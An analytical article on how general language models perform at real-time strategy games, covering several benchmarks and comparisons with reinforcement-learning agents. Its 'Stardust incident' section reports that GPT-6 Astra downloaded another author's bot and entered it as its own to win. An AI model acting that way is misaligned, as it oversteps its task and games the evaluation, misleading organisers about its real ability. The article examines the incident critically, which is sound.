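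Grok 4.6 was the extreme case. In one game at its "xhigh" setting, it issued six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never produced a combat unit. Its log for the game contains 11,138 reasoning tokens, which would take under four minutes to generate at 50 tokens a second. Slow decoding therefore can't explain most of the inactivity, and a faster version of the model might have been idle too. Swerdlow thought the problem was more a failure to keep observing and acting than a bad strategy, and the token count supports that view.

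The better models kept playing, but badly. Five minutes into the game, Astra averaged 14.7 workers and 8.3 army units, while Grok averaged 7.4 workers and 2 army units. Claude Fable usually tried to build an economy and reach advanced technology, and it won one game with Mutalisks, a flying Zerg unit. But neither Astra nor Fable could defend against simple attacks or assemble a varied army. OpenAI's models delayed advancing their technology and sent basic units into defended bases one or two at a time.

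Codex often split the work among subagents, copies of the model with separate jobs. One ran the economy, another produced the army and a third commanded it. They communicated little, so the commander sent each new soldier straight into battle while the others were planning a larger army. When Swerdlow helped direct Codex in some games, it became much better at choosing when to attack and at coordinating its subagents. Since a few instructions helped that much, Codex was probably held back by poor planning as well as latency.

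### Does more reasoning help?

Astra won more games with each increase in effort, while Sol had its worst record at its highest setting. Eighteen games per system are too few to show that Astra uses its thinking time better than Sol does.

Astra's pattern is stronger than Sol's. Even so, if Astra's low and "xhigh" settings were equally good, a split of four losses to none would occur by chance about one time in ten. If every system met every other, the "xhigh" setting won its direct games against the other two settings, but it played only one game against each. Sol's best and worst settings differ by two wins, which on its own is no evidence that one is better.

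Sol also did worse at high effort in *Realtime-Bench*'s live tests, though that evidence is weak too. Swerdlow suggests that overthinking may explain why some lower-effort settings did better in Brood War. This is plausible for Sol, which made only eight actions a minute at "xhigh".

Astra's record also differs from its results in *Gym-Anything-RT*, where extra effort barely helped at normal speed. The results are compatible because those games require quick action, whereas a slow opponent in Brood War probably won't exploit a long pause. Extra reasoning therefore seems most likely to help when acting late does moderate harm, and Astra's 18 wins don't show that "xhigh" would be the right setting against a fast opponent.

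Eighteen games are enough to detect larger differences. Two systems in the top ten each won nine games and lost nine, which is compatible with a true win rate between 29% and 71%. Astra's range at "xhigh" starts at 82%, so it is almost certainly better than both against this set of opponents.

### Why the wins don't give a human rating

A rating system predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If every model in the tournament had its rating raised or lowered by the same amount $c$, the predictions would stay the same:

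$$\Phi\left(\frac{(r_1 + c) - (r_2 + c)}{568}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{568}\right)$$

The figure of 568 comes from StarCraft II, but the same limit applies to any rating based only on games between language models. Such games can show how far apart the models are in skill, but not whether they play like novices or professionals. Finding that out requires at least one model to play an opponent whose strength against people is known.

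Swerdlow therefore based his verdict of "beginner level" on watching the games. He believes a beginner would have won every game with a photon rush, an early attack that puts defensive cannons beside the enemy's base. He may be right, given how badly the models defended, but the tournament didn't test this.

A model that ranks first among language models can still lose most of its games against other opponents. GPT-6 Astra also leads McPheeters' ranking of models that write Brood War programs in advance, yet its programs win only 7% of their games against three of the best human-written ones. *Pluto* is one candidate for a direct comparison with reinforcement learning in the same game. It is a single neural network, trained by self-play, that plays all three races and runs on an ordinary graphics card. Even a short series between Pluto and Astra would be more useful for this comparison than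 many more games among language models.

### OpenRA-RL and MicroRTS

OpenRA-RL is designed as a strict real-time test. The Red Alert engine never pauses for the agent, and the platform keeps only the latest observation, so a slow agent doesn't have to work through a backlog. Yuan and colleagues tested it with Qwen3 32B, an open model that received structured game data and had 50 tools for observing and acting. In five games against the built-in Beginner AI, the model built a small economy but never fought. The researchers conclude that even frontier models need substantial learning to master such games.

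Judging by the logs, a simpler explanation may be that the games contained very little play. The longest game lasted just over 30 minutes, enough time for about 45,000 engine updates at the normal speed of 25 a second. The engine made only 1,621, or about 65 seconds of play. The three shorter games each lasted five minutes and contained only 20 to 25 seconds of play.

In practice, the game mostly waited for the model. Ordinary commands moved the clock by an update or two, and the model had to call a tool named "advance" to make more time pass. These calls made up 57% of the total. The tool may not have worked as the model expected. In the opening of one game, the model asked for 100, 60, 130 and 80 updates in turn, but the clock moved by about 50 each time.

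In the same game, the model's plan allowed 300 updates for a power plant, 500 for a barracks and 750 for a war factory, before attacking with infantry and tanks. The game ended after 621 updates. Almost any player would have failed to attack in that time, so the lack of combat is very weak evidence of Qwen3's ability to fight. It is also weak evidence of how the model plays under time pressure, because its thinking time barely counted.

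The *MicroRTS LLM Competition* (2026), held at the IEEE's World Congress on Computational Intelligence, uses a much smaller strategy game on maps of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 squares. Models play six fixed programs. One acts mostly at random, three rush the enemy with one type of unit, and the other two, Tiamat and CoacAI, are stronger. A model's score, from 0 to 100, is its average over the two maps. Because the opponents are fixed, a model's results don't depend on which other models take part, unlike in Brood War Bench. But it's unclear from the leaderboard whether the game waits for each reply, so the scores can't be used as evidence about live control.

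### Letting something else play while the model thinks

Some newer harnesses are designed on the assumption that a general model will be slow, and give it ways to keep playing. *AutoPILOT* (2026) tests agents on games that don't pause while they think or use tools. The model can send a single input, run a short sequence of inputs whose effect it has already seen, or write a small program that reads the screen and keeps playing while the model thinks. The model is told to leave a program running only if the program already works.

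An agent has 2,000 seconds of game time, at most 100 replies and at most 2,000 inputs. If it uses the full time, it can reply only once every 20 seconds on average, but it can make an average of 20 inputs per reply. A model therefore does better if it prepares several actions at once. A good score would show that the model can organize fast play, but not that it can react quickly itself.

Live play is also much easier when failure does little harm. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), Faldor, Singh and Raileanu of Google DeepMind gave four agents one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters. They succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes on Easy difficulty and died 605 times, or about once every three minutes.

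The models reached the dragon's world in Minecraft after 13 and a half hours, then took another 13 hours to destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon. Their persistence is impressive, especially since no person wrote game logic for them or intervened. But a Minecraft player who dies can come back and try again, while a StarCraft player who loses the army at the wrong moment usually loses the game. The run shows that general models can pursue a goal in a live world for more than a day, but it doesn't show that they can act fast enough to win fights.

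### Models trained to use a keyboard and mouse

Another line of work takes a general model that can read images and trains it further on gameplay, so that it can look at the screen and press keys like a person. One reason for this work was that models without gameplay training were slow to act. *CombatVLA* (2025) reports that earlier agents built on very large models such as GPT-4o could take more than 60 seconds to act, and proposes a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, for combat games.

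Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) receives 720p video frames and no hidden information from the game. It writes its actions as structured text, which a program converts into mouse movements, clicks and presses of any of 96 keys. DeepMind taught it this format by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. SIMA 2 can also write out reasoning and talk to the player, so it keeps some of the abilities of a general language model.

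Like other models of this kind, SIMA 2 produces its actions in chunks. The agent in *Lumine* (2025) receives a screen image five times a second but controls the keyboard and mouse 30 times a second, so each image must guide six steps of action. It writes out reasoning only when necessary. This makes it far faster than Astra in Brood War, but it can't correct the actions within a chunk if something unexpected happens just after it receives the image.

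The Chinese game company miHoYo has adopted a similar design. In October 2026, researchers from the company and several universities released the GameScaling family of models, as reported in TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games through keyboard and mouse* (2026). According to a machine-written news brief, DoNews' *米哈游联合多所高校开源GameScaling游戏AI模型系列*, the models have between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, learned from 1,600 hours of gameplay, and produce six steps per output, covering about 200 milliseconds. That would be 30 steps a second, the same as Lumine.

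A month later the company's researchers presented another model, Gamer. Sada (2026) reports in *miHoYo develops AI model that can play complex games* that it also samples the screen five times a second. In footage from the company's own game Honkai: Star Rail, it follows characters, completes main quests and clears enemy encounters. It also finished several mini-games, some requiring precise timing.

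Whether such a model counts as general depends on how well it plays games it did not train on. Lumine trained in miHoYo's Genshin Impact. Without further training, it completed 100-minute missions in Wuthering Waves and the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail. This is good evidence that some of its skill carries over. However, all three are adventure games in which the player explores a 3D world and follows quests, and fights in Honkai: Star Rail are turn-based, so a slow reply there does little harm.

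*Game2Player* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on recordings of play by programs and other models, then compared it with the original model in games excluded from training. In a platform game where the length of a key press largely determines how far the character jumps, the original model made 12.3% progress and the trained model made 92.5%. The trained model set an explicit duration for 47% of its key presses, compared with 1% for the original. In a bowling game where the player steers a ball into 40 bricks, the original destroyed 2 bricks and the trained model destroyed 39.

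These are selected examples, and a limit of 100 steps measures something different from a limit in seconds. But both models had the same instructions and harness, so the training must have caused the difference between them. The original model could have held a key for a chosen time but almost never did. Some failures of general models in live games may therefore come from not knowing how to use the controls. A faster model wouldn't fix that, but moderate practice on other games might.

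The keyboard-and-mouse models are close to purpose-trained agents in the games they trained on, but in a new game they resemble general models that have practiced using the controls. Most of them learned mainly by imitation, as AlphaStar did at first. AlphaStar became far stronger with reinforcement learning, and if these models respond similarly, they may have a lot of room to improve. So far they have succeeded mostly at controlling a single character, and none of these results involves running an economy while commanding an army.

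### The League of Legends challenge

The most ambitious proposed test of a general model in live play is a match against professionals at League of Legends, a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2. In November 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok 5, a future model from his company xAI, would play the best human team in 2026. He said the model would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, and would react and click no faster than a person. There seems to be no public record of the match taking place.

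A win under those conditions would in one respect be a stronger result than OpenAI Five's victory over OG, because OpenAI Five read its observations from the game's software. Whether it would count as a win for a general model depends on how much xAI trained the model on the game.

*LOLPlay* (2026) tests nine combinations of model and effort setting on League of Legends tasks. Its setup shows how far ordinary harnesses are from such a match. The model receives a screenshot and returns one mouse or keyboard action, with only its last three turns as history. At the pace of the agents in *Realtime-Bench*, a model would make 5 to 21 actions a minute, and its history would cover the last 9 to 33 seconds of the game.

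Developers who want faster play in this genre have turned to training. *MOBA-VL* (2026) recorded about 1,000 minutes of people playing Honor of Kings, a similar game for phones, and saved the screen and the player's mouse actions every 50 milliseconds. It used these recordings to train a second model that infers a player's action from the change on the screen. With such a model, researchers can turn ordinary gameplay videos into training data, so they need to record much less play themselves. The resulting agent plays live matches from screenshots, but only after substantial training on the game.

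## Having the model write the controller in advance

A controller written by the model in advance avoids the delay of running the model during play. The model may spend an hour working out how to stop an early attack, but once the match begins, only the program's running time affects how quickly it responds.

Brood War runs at 24 frames (updates of the game) a second, so a program has about 42 milliseconds per frame. In each frame it reads what its side can see, updates its stored data and sends orders to any number of units. Competitions between such programs, or bots, enforce time limits. The Brood War contest at AIIDE (2019), a conference on AI in games, penalized bots for slow computation, and a bot that exceeded the limit lost the game. GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.8 seconds per action in its live games for Swerdlow, and a program can act 115 times in that period.

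This speed makes it practical to control units one by one. LLM Skirmish (2026) is a benchmark in which models write programs for a small strategy game. Claude Opus 4.5's programs tended to use kiting, in which ranged units back away while shooting so that the enemy never reaches them. Kiting requires constant small corrections that a language model can't make in live play, but its rule fits in a few lines of code.

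A controller written in advance may not handle unexpected tactics, such as a photon rush, in which the opponent builds cannons beside the player's base. A model playing live could recognize the threat, even if it responded late. A prewritten program responds sensibly only if it includes code that detects the cannons or a more general rule that happens to apply. Otherwise, it may keep sending workers past the cannons until every worker is dead.

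A program doesn't need a separate rule for every situation, though. Many Brood War bots include a combat simulator that estimates the result of a battle before the bot commits to it, so the author doesn't have to list every possible pair of armies. Bots can also learn a little from one game to the next. AIIDE let them save files between games, so they could record, for example, which opening worked against which opponent.

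### Programs for small battles

*A New Approach to Solving SMAC Task* (2024) introduced LLM-SMAC, an early version of this idea. SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, is a set of StarCraft II battles in which a fixed group of units has to defeat an enemy group, with no economy to manage. LLM-SMAC gives a language model a description of the battle and asks it to code a decision tree, which is a series of nested if-then rules. For example, a tree might have a unit attack the weakest enemy in range if its weapon is ready and step back if it isn't. The model then revises the code.

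The researchers objected that reinforcement learning often takes up to a million steps of play to train a network for one of these battles, and that the network is hard to interpret and transfers poorly to other battles. A million steps is not much by the standards of larger games, so the stronger reason to prefer a decision tree is probably that a person can read it and see why a unit retreated.

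LLM Skirmish, from February 2026, adds an economy and an opponent that also improves. Each side starts with one soldier, three economic units and one building that produces units, and tries to destroy the other side's building within 2,000 frames. The models write their strategies using a version of the programming interface from Screeps, a strategy game that people play by writing JavaScript. A program may compute for up to one second per frame, about 24 times as long as Brood War allows at normal speed, so programs don't need to be very efficient.

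A tournament has five rounds. After each round, the models can study their match results and rewrite their programs, so they can reason about situations they didn't foresee, but only after the round in which those situations arose. Over five tournaments, each model played 100 matches and wrote 25 programs. To check whether the later programs were better, the organizers simulated matches between all 125 programs. This is a good design because a model could improve and still win tournament matches less often if its rivals improved more.

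| Model | Won–lost in the tournaments | Change in average win rate from round 1 to round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85–15 | +20% |
| GPT 5.2 | 68–32 | +7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39–61 | +6% |
| GLM 4.7 | 32–68 | +16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26–74 | Fell from 70% in round 1 to an average of 15% in rounds 2–5 |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the best programs in the first round. They were about a quarter as long as those of the two leading models, and they mostly built cheap fighters and rushed the enemy base. Gemini then read more of the earlier results than any other model, and its programs became the worst of any model's. LLM Skirmish suggests that context rot, a decline in a model's work as its input fills up, may be the cause, but acknowledges that the harness may have been a poor fit for Gemini.

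Longer programs weren't reliably better. One of GPT 5.2's fifth-round programs had 39 helper functions and ranked in the bottom tenth. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote short programs, with win rates ranging from 6.5% to 75%.

These five models are well behind those of late 2026. Like the models in Swerdlow's tournament, they played only one another, and without outside opponents the results don't measure absolute skill.

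### StarSkirmish

Brood War has many such opponents. Hobbyists and researchers have been writing bots for it since 2009, using an interface called BWAPI that lets programs play the game. One of the best is Stardust, which Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen created in 2020. Its project page lists 2,123 changes to the code.

*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) used hand-written bots like these to measure ten language models in September, and a second version, v0.2, followed in October with nine models. Each model has one hour to write a C++ bot that plays Protoss. The model starts from a skeleton that only mines minerals. It also receives the source code of three simple demonstration bots, a combat simulator and a map-analysis library, so it doesn't have to invent the basic tools. Stardust relies on the same library and a modified version of the same simulator.

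During the hour, the model repeatedly compiles its bot, plays a batch of practice games against opponents of a chosen strength, reads the reports and changes the code. The reports give the timing of each building and summarize the fights and the economy. In v0.2, the model can also read its own bot's log. Only the version in the folder when the hour ends counts, so a model that leaves its code half-rewritten may have no working bot.

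A model's speed therefore still matters, though much less than in live play. Artificial Analysis lists Astra at 45 tokens a second at maximum effort. At that speed, one copy could write at most about 160,000 tokens in the hour, and fewer because it would spend some of that time waiting for practice games to finish.

Each model goes through the hour five times and so produces five bots. They play only other Protoss bots, on three maps for two players. The two versions of the benchmark differ in several other ways:

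| | v0.1, September 2026 | v0.2, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The same one for every model | Each developer's own coding agent, such as Codex or Claude Code |
| Reasoning effort | High | Maximum available |
| Opponents | 9 competitive hand-written bots, 3 demonstration bots and the other models' bots | 10 competitive hand-written bots and 3 demonstration bots |
| Games per pair of bots | 6 | 18 |
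| Score | Scaled from Elo ratings | Plain win rate |

In v0.1, McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to all the games at once. The chance that a bot rated $R$ beats one rated $R_i$ is

$$P(R, R_i) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_i - R)/400}}$$

Averaging this over the twelve bots that didn't come from models gives an expected win rate, $G(R)$. The score then places a model between the weakest demonstration bot, at 0, and Stardust, at 100:

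$$\text{score} = 100 \cdot \frac{G(R) - G(R_{\text{weakest}})}{G(R_{\text{Stardust}}) - G(R_{\text{weakest}})}$$

If Stardust's expected win rate were 85% and the weakest bot's were 5%, a model with 45% would score 50. In v0.2 the same model would score 45, so a change in score between the two versions doesn't by itself show that a model improved or declined. Plain win rates against a fixed roster are easier to interpret, and McPheeters can add a new model without replaying existing games.

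### What the scores show

In v0.1, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly tied for first place. In v0.2, Astra was clearly first and GPT-6.1 Sol was second, followed by Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with scores between 37 and 39. It is hard to tell why Opus fell behind Astra, because the harness, reasoning effort, scoring and roster all changed at once.

Three of the 13 opponents in v0.2 are demonstration bots, so a bot that won every game against them and lost all the others would score 23. A score of 37 after an hour's work therefore means winning at least 18% of games against the competitive hand-written bots.

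The best bots are still far stronger. Astra's bots won 7% of their games against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, or about 19 of 270 (five bots each played 18 games against each opponent). The true rate is plausibly between 5% and 11%. A 7% win rate corresponds to an Elo rating about 450 points below the opponent's.

McPheeters acknowledges that the one-hour limit holds the models back, but adds that three small maps make the task much easier than a real bot tournament. Both points seem right, and the time limit may matter more in the long run. Stardust's author has had years to improve it, and McPheeters plans versions with much longer working periods. The 7% measures what a model can write in an hour, and a model with a week might do far better.

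All three of these top opponents are hand-written programs, not neural networks trained by reinforcement learning as AlphaStar was, so StarSkirmish does not compare language models with reinforcement learning agents. It also can't directly compare the models with human players, because Stardust's author optimized it mostly for games against other bots.

McPheeters found that the strongest predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots on the roster. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing these bots early in the hour, while still losing to them. Three of the weaker models, Muse Wonder Full, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, rarely or never played them.

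Practicing against strong opponents probably helps, since it exposes faults that weak opponents don't exploit. But a correlation across nine models can't establish this, because a model that programs better may get a bot working sooner and only then have a reason to look for harder opponents. Claude Fable 5.1 also doesn't fit the pattern, since it scored 37 while practicing almost entirely against weaker bots. McPheeters could settle the question by giving every model the same practice schedule.

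A model's score also depends on luck within the hour. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for Astra and 8 for Claude Opus 5.5, so a test with one run per model could easily have ranked the models in the middle of the table differently.

The scores seem to measure a particular kind of programming more than general ability. They correlate with results on olympiad problems in C++, but only weakly (0.26) with Artificial Analysis' overall index, on which Astra is tied for fourth among the nine models. McPheeters suggests that developers have tuned their models to the most widely reported benchmarks. With only nine models, though, the 0.26 figure is very imprecise.

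Astra probably plays better by writing a program than by giving orders live. Its programs win some games even against the best hand-written bots, while its live play couldn't stop simple attacks. A match between the two would settle the question, and it should be possible to arrange because Swerdlow's and McPheeters' tests both use Brood War.

### The Stardust incident

On October 2, 2026, between the two versions of the benchmark, spectators watched bots written by Astra and Claude play each other and human-made bots. Kotzer (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, reports that Astra struggled through the day, then downloaded the bot Stardust and entered it in place of its own. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code to keep the copy from contaminating it, and let the model continue.

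A few hours later, McPheeters said that Astra could beat top-tier bots. Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) reports that only one opponent, Pluto, remained.

The headlines overstate the evidence. The claim that Astra "got frustrated" comes from a spectator's post, and Kotzer doesn't quote the model's reasoning. Kotzer also accuses the model of lying but doesn't describe any false statement. Whether Astra cheated depends partly on its instructions, which neither Kotzer nor Europa Press quotes. If McPheeters asked it to write a bot, as in the benchmark, then entering someone else's plainly didn't follow the instructions. If McPheeters stressed winning and didn't mention existing code, the instructions are partly at fault.

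People have done much the same. In 2018, other entrants entered many barely altered copies of Locutus, an earlier bot by Stardust's author, in tournaments. He therefore forbids anyone, in Stardust's license, to enter a modified copy in a StarCraft AI competition without his written consent.

The main problem in judging such tests is that a win rate doesn't show who wrote the code. An exact copy of Stardust would score about 100 on the v0.1 scale, and would look like a major advance to anyone who hadn't checked the files. So an organizer has to compare each bot's code with that of known bots, or at least check what the model downloaded.

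Restoring the old files may not have been enough either, because if Astra had read Stardust's code, that code could still have been in its context, the text the model works from, and shaped what it wrote next. Kotzer and Europa Press don't say whether McPheeters also cleared the context. This makes Astra's later success against the top bots hard to interpret, especially compared with the 7% in v0.2. Astra evidently also had much longer than an hour, which is another likely reason for the difference. It is also unclear how many games Astra had to win for McPheeters to count a bot as beaten.

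In v0.2 the models have no internet access, so they can't repeat the download, although McPheeters doesn't present this as a response to the incident. A model may still reproduce parts of Stardust's code from memory, since the code is public and may have been in its training data.

### A thousand games, probably against Pluto

A second result of the contest received less attention. Two days after the download, McPheeters asked on social media whether Astra could avoid going "0 — 1000". Two hours later he answered that it could not, according to EditorDavid's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026). EditorDavid doesn't name the opponent, but it was very likely Pluto, which Europa Press reports was the only one left.

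Kotzer and Europa Press misleadingly describe Pluto as a human-made bot. People built it, but it learned its strategy through self-play. If Pluto was the opponent, a purpose-trained agent won every game against a program written by a general language model. With no wins in 1,000 independent games, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for the program's win rate is 0.4%.

A fixed program can lose a thousand games because of one serious flaw, so the score may exaggerate the difference in skill. The result also comes from two social media posts, not a documented experiment. Still, it is the closest thing to a direct comparison in Brood War, and it strongly favors the trained agent.

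### Having the model train the controller

In all these tests the language model writes the rules. Some researchers have also automated improving them. *From Code to Play*, by Eberhardinger, Goodman and colleagues, uses hill climbing. The language model writes a program and then changes it, and the changed version replaces the old one if it scores better. *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (2025) has models write bots and improves the bots through games against each other.

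This resembles reinforcement learning, with a program in place of a network. But every change requires a language model to write code, which can take minutes, whereas a training run can adjust millions of network parameters in a fraction of a second. A search over programs can therefore make far fewer attempts, so each one has to be better chosen.

A model could combine the two approaches by setting up the reinforcement learning itself. It would write the code that connects a network to the game, choose the observations, actions and reward, start the training, and fix any problems. The finished controller would be a purpose-trained agent and would run at the speed of one. It could also learn responses that neither the model nor anyone else had thought to write down, which would reduce the main weakness of a hand-written program.

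The cost of computing need not be an obstacle in simpler games. The agents in *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and in Voss's article on Warcraft III needed very little hardware. A company could easily afford Straka's training run, though it took too long for an hour-long test. AlphaStar's training would be harder to afford.

The engineering is probably harder. Straka's success, for example, depended on a rewritten, much faster simulator. Neither StarSkirmish nor LLM Skirmish tests whether a language model would think of writing one and do it correctly, since both require only a program. Success is plausible because the models are skilled at programming, but a training run can also fail for reasons that don't show up as errors in the code, such as a reward that encourages the wrong habit.

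A fair test would give the model a simulator, a fixed amount of computing and several days, and then play the resulting agent against Stardust and Pluto. A team of engineers with the same resources would make a useful comparison. The organizer would also need to block access to existing agents, because the model could otherwise download Stardust or a trained network instead of building its own agent.

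McPheeters is already working with a company, Good Start Labs, to offer StarSkirmish as a reinforcement learning environment, but apparently for a different purpose. The language model itself would presumably be trained, earning reward when the bots it writes win. Its bots would probably improve a great deal, but its score would then partly reflect practice at StarSkirmish, so it would no longer count as a general language model on this task.

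## Testing control of many units and cooperation with teammates

A program can send orders to every unit in a single frame once its author has decided what each unit should do, but an agent that chooses its actions during play has to decide this itself. In one version of the problem, a single commander directs many units using shared information, as AlphaStar did. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) compares this kind of player to a puppeteer. In the other, several agents have to cooperate while each chooses its own actions without access to the others' reasoning.

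A commander with two medics and two wounded soldiers can send one medic to each. Two medics who decide separately may both run to the same soldier, even if both act quickly and sensibly. Success at controlling many units is weak evidence of success at cooperating with teammates, and vice versa, because a commander never has to guess what a teammate will do and a team member may have only one unit to control.

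### How joint actions multiply

If a commander has ten units and each has eight options, the number of possible joint actions is

$$8^{10} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

A commander that evaluated a million of these combinations per second would need about 18 minutes for a single decision. If each unit instead compares only its own options, the team has $10 \times 8 = 80$ options to consider.

Real test battles have similar numbers. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 12 actions per unit for a battle of five Marines against six, so the team has $12^5$, or 248,832, joint actions. In all three battles it lists, a unit has six more actions than there are enemies. If the same rule holds for 27 Marines against 30, each Marine has 36 actions and the team has about $10^{42}$ joint actions.

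A language model that writes its orders one at a time doesn't have to compare all these combinations either, because each order can take the earlier ones into account. But each additional unit makes the reply longer, so it takes more time to generate.

### How QMIX and MAPPO learn to coordinate

QMIX and MAPPO are standard methods for training a team. Both use centralised training with decentralised execution, so the training program can use information about the whole battle, but each unit later acts only on its own observations.

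Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe QMIX. For each unit $a$, a network estimates a value $Q_a$ for every action the unit could take. During training, a second network, the mixing network, combines the values of the chosen actions into $Q_{tot}$, an estimate of the reward the team as a whole will receive. The mixing network has to obey one rule:

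$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every unit } a$$

If one unit's value $Q_a$ rises, the team's value $Q_{tot}$ can't fall, so the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$ is the one in which every unit picks the action with its own highest $Q_a$. Ten units with eight options each can find it by checking 80 values instead of about a billion.

The rule also limits what QMIX can represent. For example, two soldiers might win if they attack together, lose badly if only one attacks, and break even if both retreat. Attacking is then better for each soldier only if the other attacks too. QMIX has to rank each soldier's actions independently of what the other chooses at that moment, so it can't represent these payoffs exactly. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge later work showing that this limit can prevent QMIX from learning the best policy. A method called QTRAN avoids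 the limit in theory but performs poorly in complex battles.

MAPPO trains each unit's action probabilities directly. A separate network, the critic, estimates during training how well the team is likely to do from its current situation. The advantage $A$ measures how much better or worse things went than the critic expected. If $w$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, training tries to raise

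$$\min\left(wA,\ \text{clip}(w, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

where "clip" limits $w$ to the range between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a successful action more than 20% likelier in one update brings no extra benefit, so a few lucky battles can't overturn everything the team has learned.

During a battle, the units don't need the mixing network or the critic. They also don't need to send messages, because they trained together and each learned to act in ways that fit what the others usually do. OpenAI Five's heroes coordinated in much the same way.

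This practice doesn't carry over easily to battles of a different size. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) reports that QMIX and MAPPO won every game in a battle of two Stalkers and three Zealots per side, but couldn't transfer to one with three Stalkers and five Zealots. The number of actions depends on the number of enemies, so the trained network doesn't fit the larger battle, whereas a general language model only needs a longer list of options.

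### Battles with weak opponents

Most research on these methods uses SMAC, the set of small StarCraft II battles. A separate agent controls each unit. *SMACv2* (2022) notes that the units have a limited field of view and no explicit way to communicate during a test. Some battles require a particular tactic. In one, six Zealots must block a narrow corridor to survive an attack by 24 Zerglings.

By the early 2020s, trained teams won nearly every game in many of these battles, but the opponents were much weaker than their label suggested. SMAC's developers described the enemy as the built-in AI at a "very difficult" setting. *SMAClite* (2023) reports that changing this setting while keeping the random numbers fixed gave results that matched to at least ten decimal places. The paper concludes that the built-in AI never gave the enemy any orders. A script in each map told the enemy units to advance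 to a point and attack along the way.

*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu et al., 2024) found that enemy units could get stuck at that point, and that trained teams had learned to hide at first and then kill the stuck units one by one. The benchmark replaces the single script with several, written with the help of language models, and picks one at random for each battle.

Battles are much harder when the enemy's tactics vary unpredictably. Deng and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO to fight with ten Marines against eleven. Both won all or nearly all of their games against an enemy that always shot at the nearest Marine, and against one that always shot at the weakest. When the enemy chose between these tactics at random, QMIX won 37% of games and MAPPO 39% after the same amount of training. The right response depends on the tactic, so the team first has to work out which one it is facing. A wounded Marine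 should retreat from an enemy that shoots at the nearest target, but if the enemy shoots at the weakest, it should step forward and draw fire while the others attack.

### JEV-Star in small battles

SMAC-Hard comes closest to a direct comparison between general models and trained teams. Ma and colleagues tested JEV-Star on 35 of its maps, with three battles per map. GPT-6 Astra wrote one tactical plan for each map, and Jev then chose each unit's action from that unit's own list of moves and targets. The game paused until all the choices had arrived, then advanced by eight loops, so slow answers were not penalized.

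With GPT-6 Astra's plans, the system won 7 of 105 battles and eliminated 37.69% of enemy units on average. Jev alone won 3 and eliminated 16.50%. The four extra wins could easily be due to chance. The rise in eliminations is more convincing because the rate increased on 25 maps and fell on only three. But Ma and colleagues also improved the menus and the code between the two tests, as they did for the full games, so the plans may not account for all of the improvement.

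In one battle with 22 units on each side, Jev alone killed only two enemies before losing. With a plan that put infantry in front of the tanks and sent wounded soldiers back for healing, it won with nine units left. But in the simplest battle, three Marines against three, the combined system lost all three games, although it killed two thirds of the enemies on average.

Deng and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO for 10 million steps on 23 of the same maps. The table shows some of the results, and its averages cover all 23 maps.

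| Battle | JEV-Star: wins | JEV-Star: enemies eliminated | QMIX: win rate | MAPPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines against 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% | 99% | 100% |
| 8 Marines against 8 | 1 of 3 | 71% | 96% | 64% |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side | 1 of 3 | 67% | 41% | 87% |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 0 of 3 | 20% | 34% | 94% |
| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 1 of 3 | 76% | 79% | 97% |
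| 27 Marines against 30 | 0 of 3 | 28% | 3% | 9% |
| 2 Marines against 1 Zealot | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 23 maps | 5 of 69 (7%) | 46% | 58% | 57% |

The trained teams did far better, but the conditions differed in several ways:

| | JEV-Star | QMIX and MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Every choice uses what the whole team can see | Each unit uses only what it sees itself |
| Control | One model chooses for all units, guided by a shared plan | Each unit follows its own trained policy |
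| Practice | None | 10 million steps on each map |
| Opponents | SMAC-Hard's, though perhaps with different scripts | A random mix of scripts, the same in training and testing |
| Games | 3 per map | 32 per evaluation, repeated for five training runs |

The shared vision helps JEV-Star, which makes its low win rate more striking. The practice helps the trained teams and is probably the most important difference. Deng and colleagues also trained teams against SMAC's original script and then tested them against the new scripts, which the teams had never met. QMIX's average win rate was 12% and MAPPO's was 11%, with no wins on more than half of the maps. JEV-Star won 5 of its 69 battles, which is compatible with a true win rate of roughly 3% to 16%. So the trained teams may have had little or no advantage against unfamiliar opponents over a system that had never practiced.

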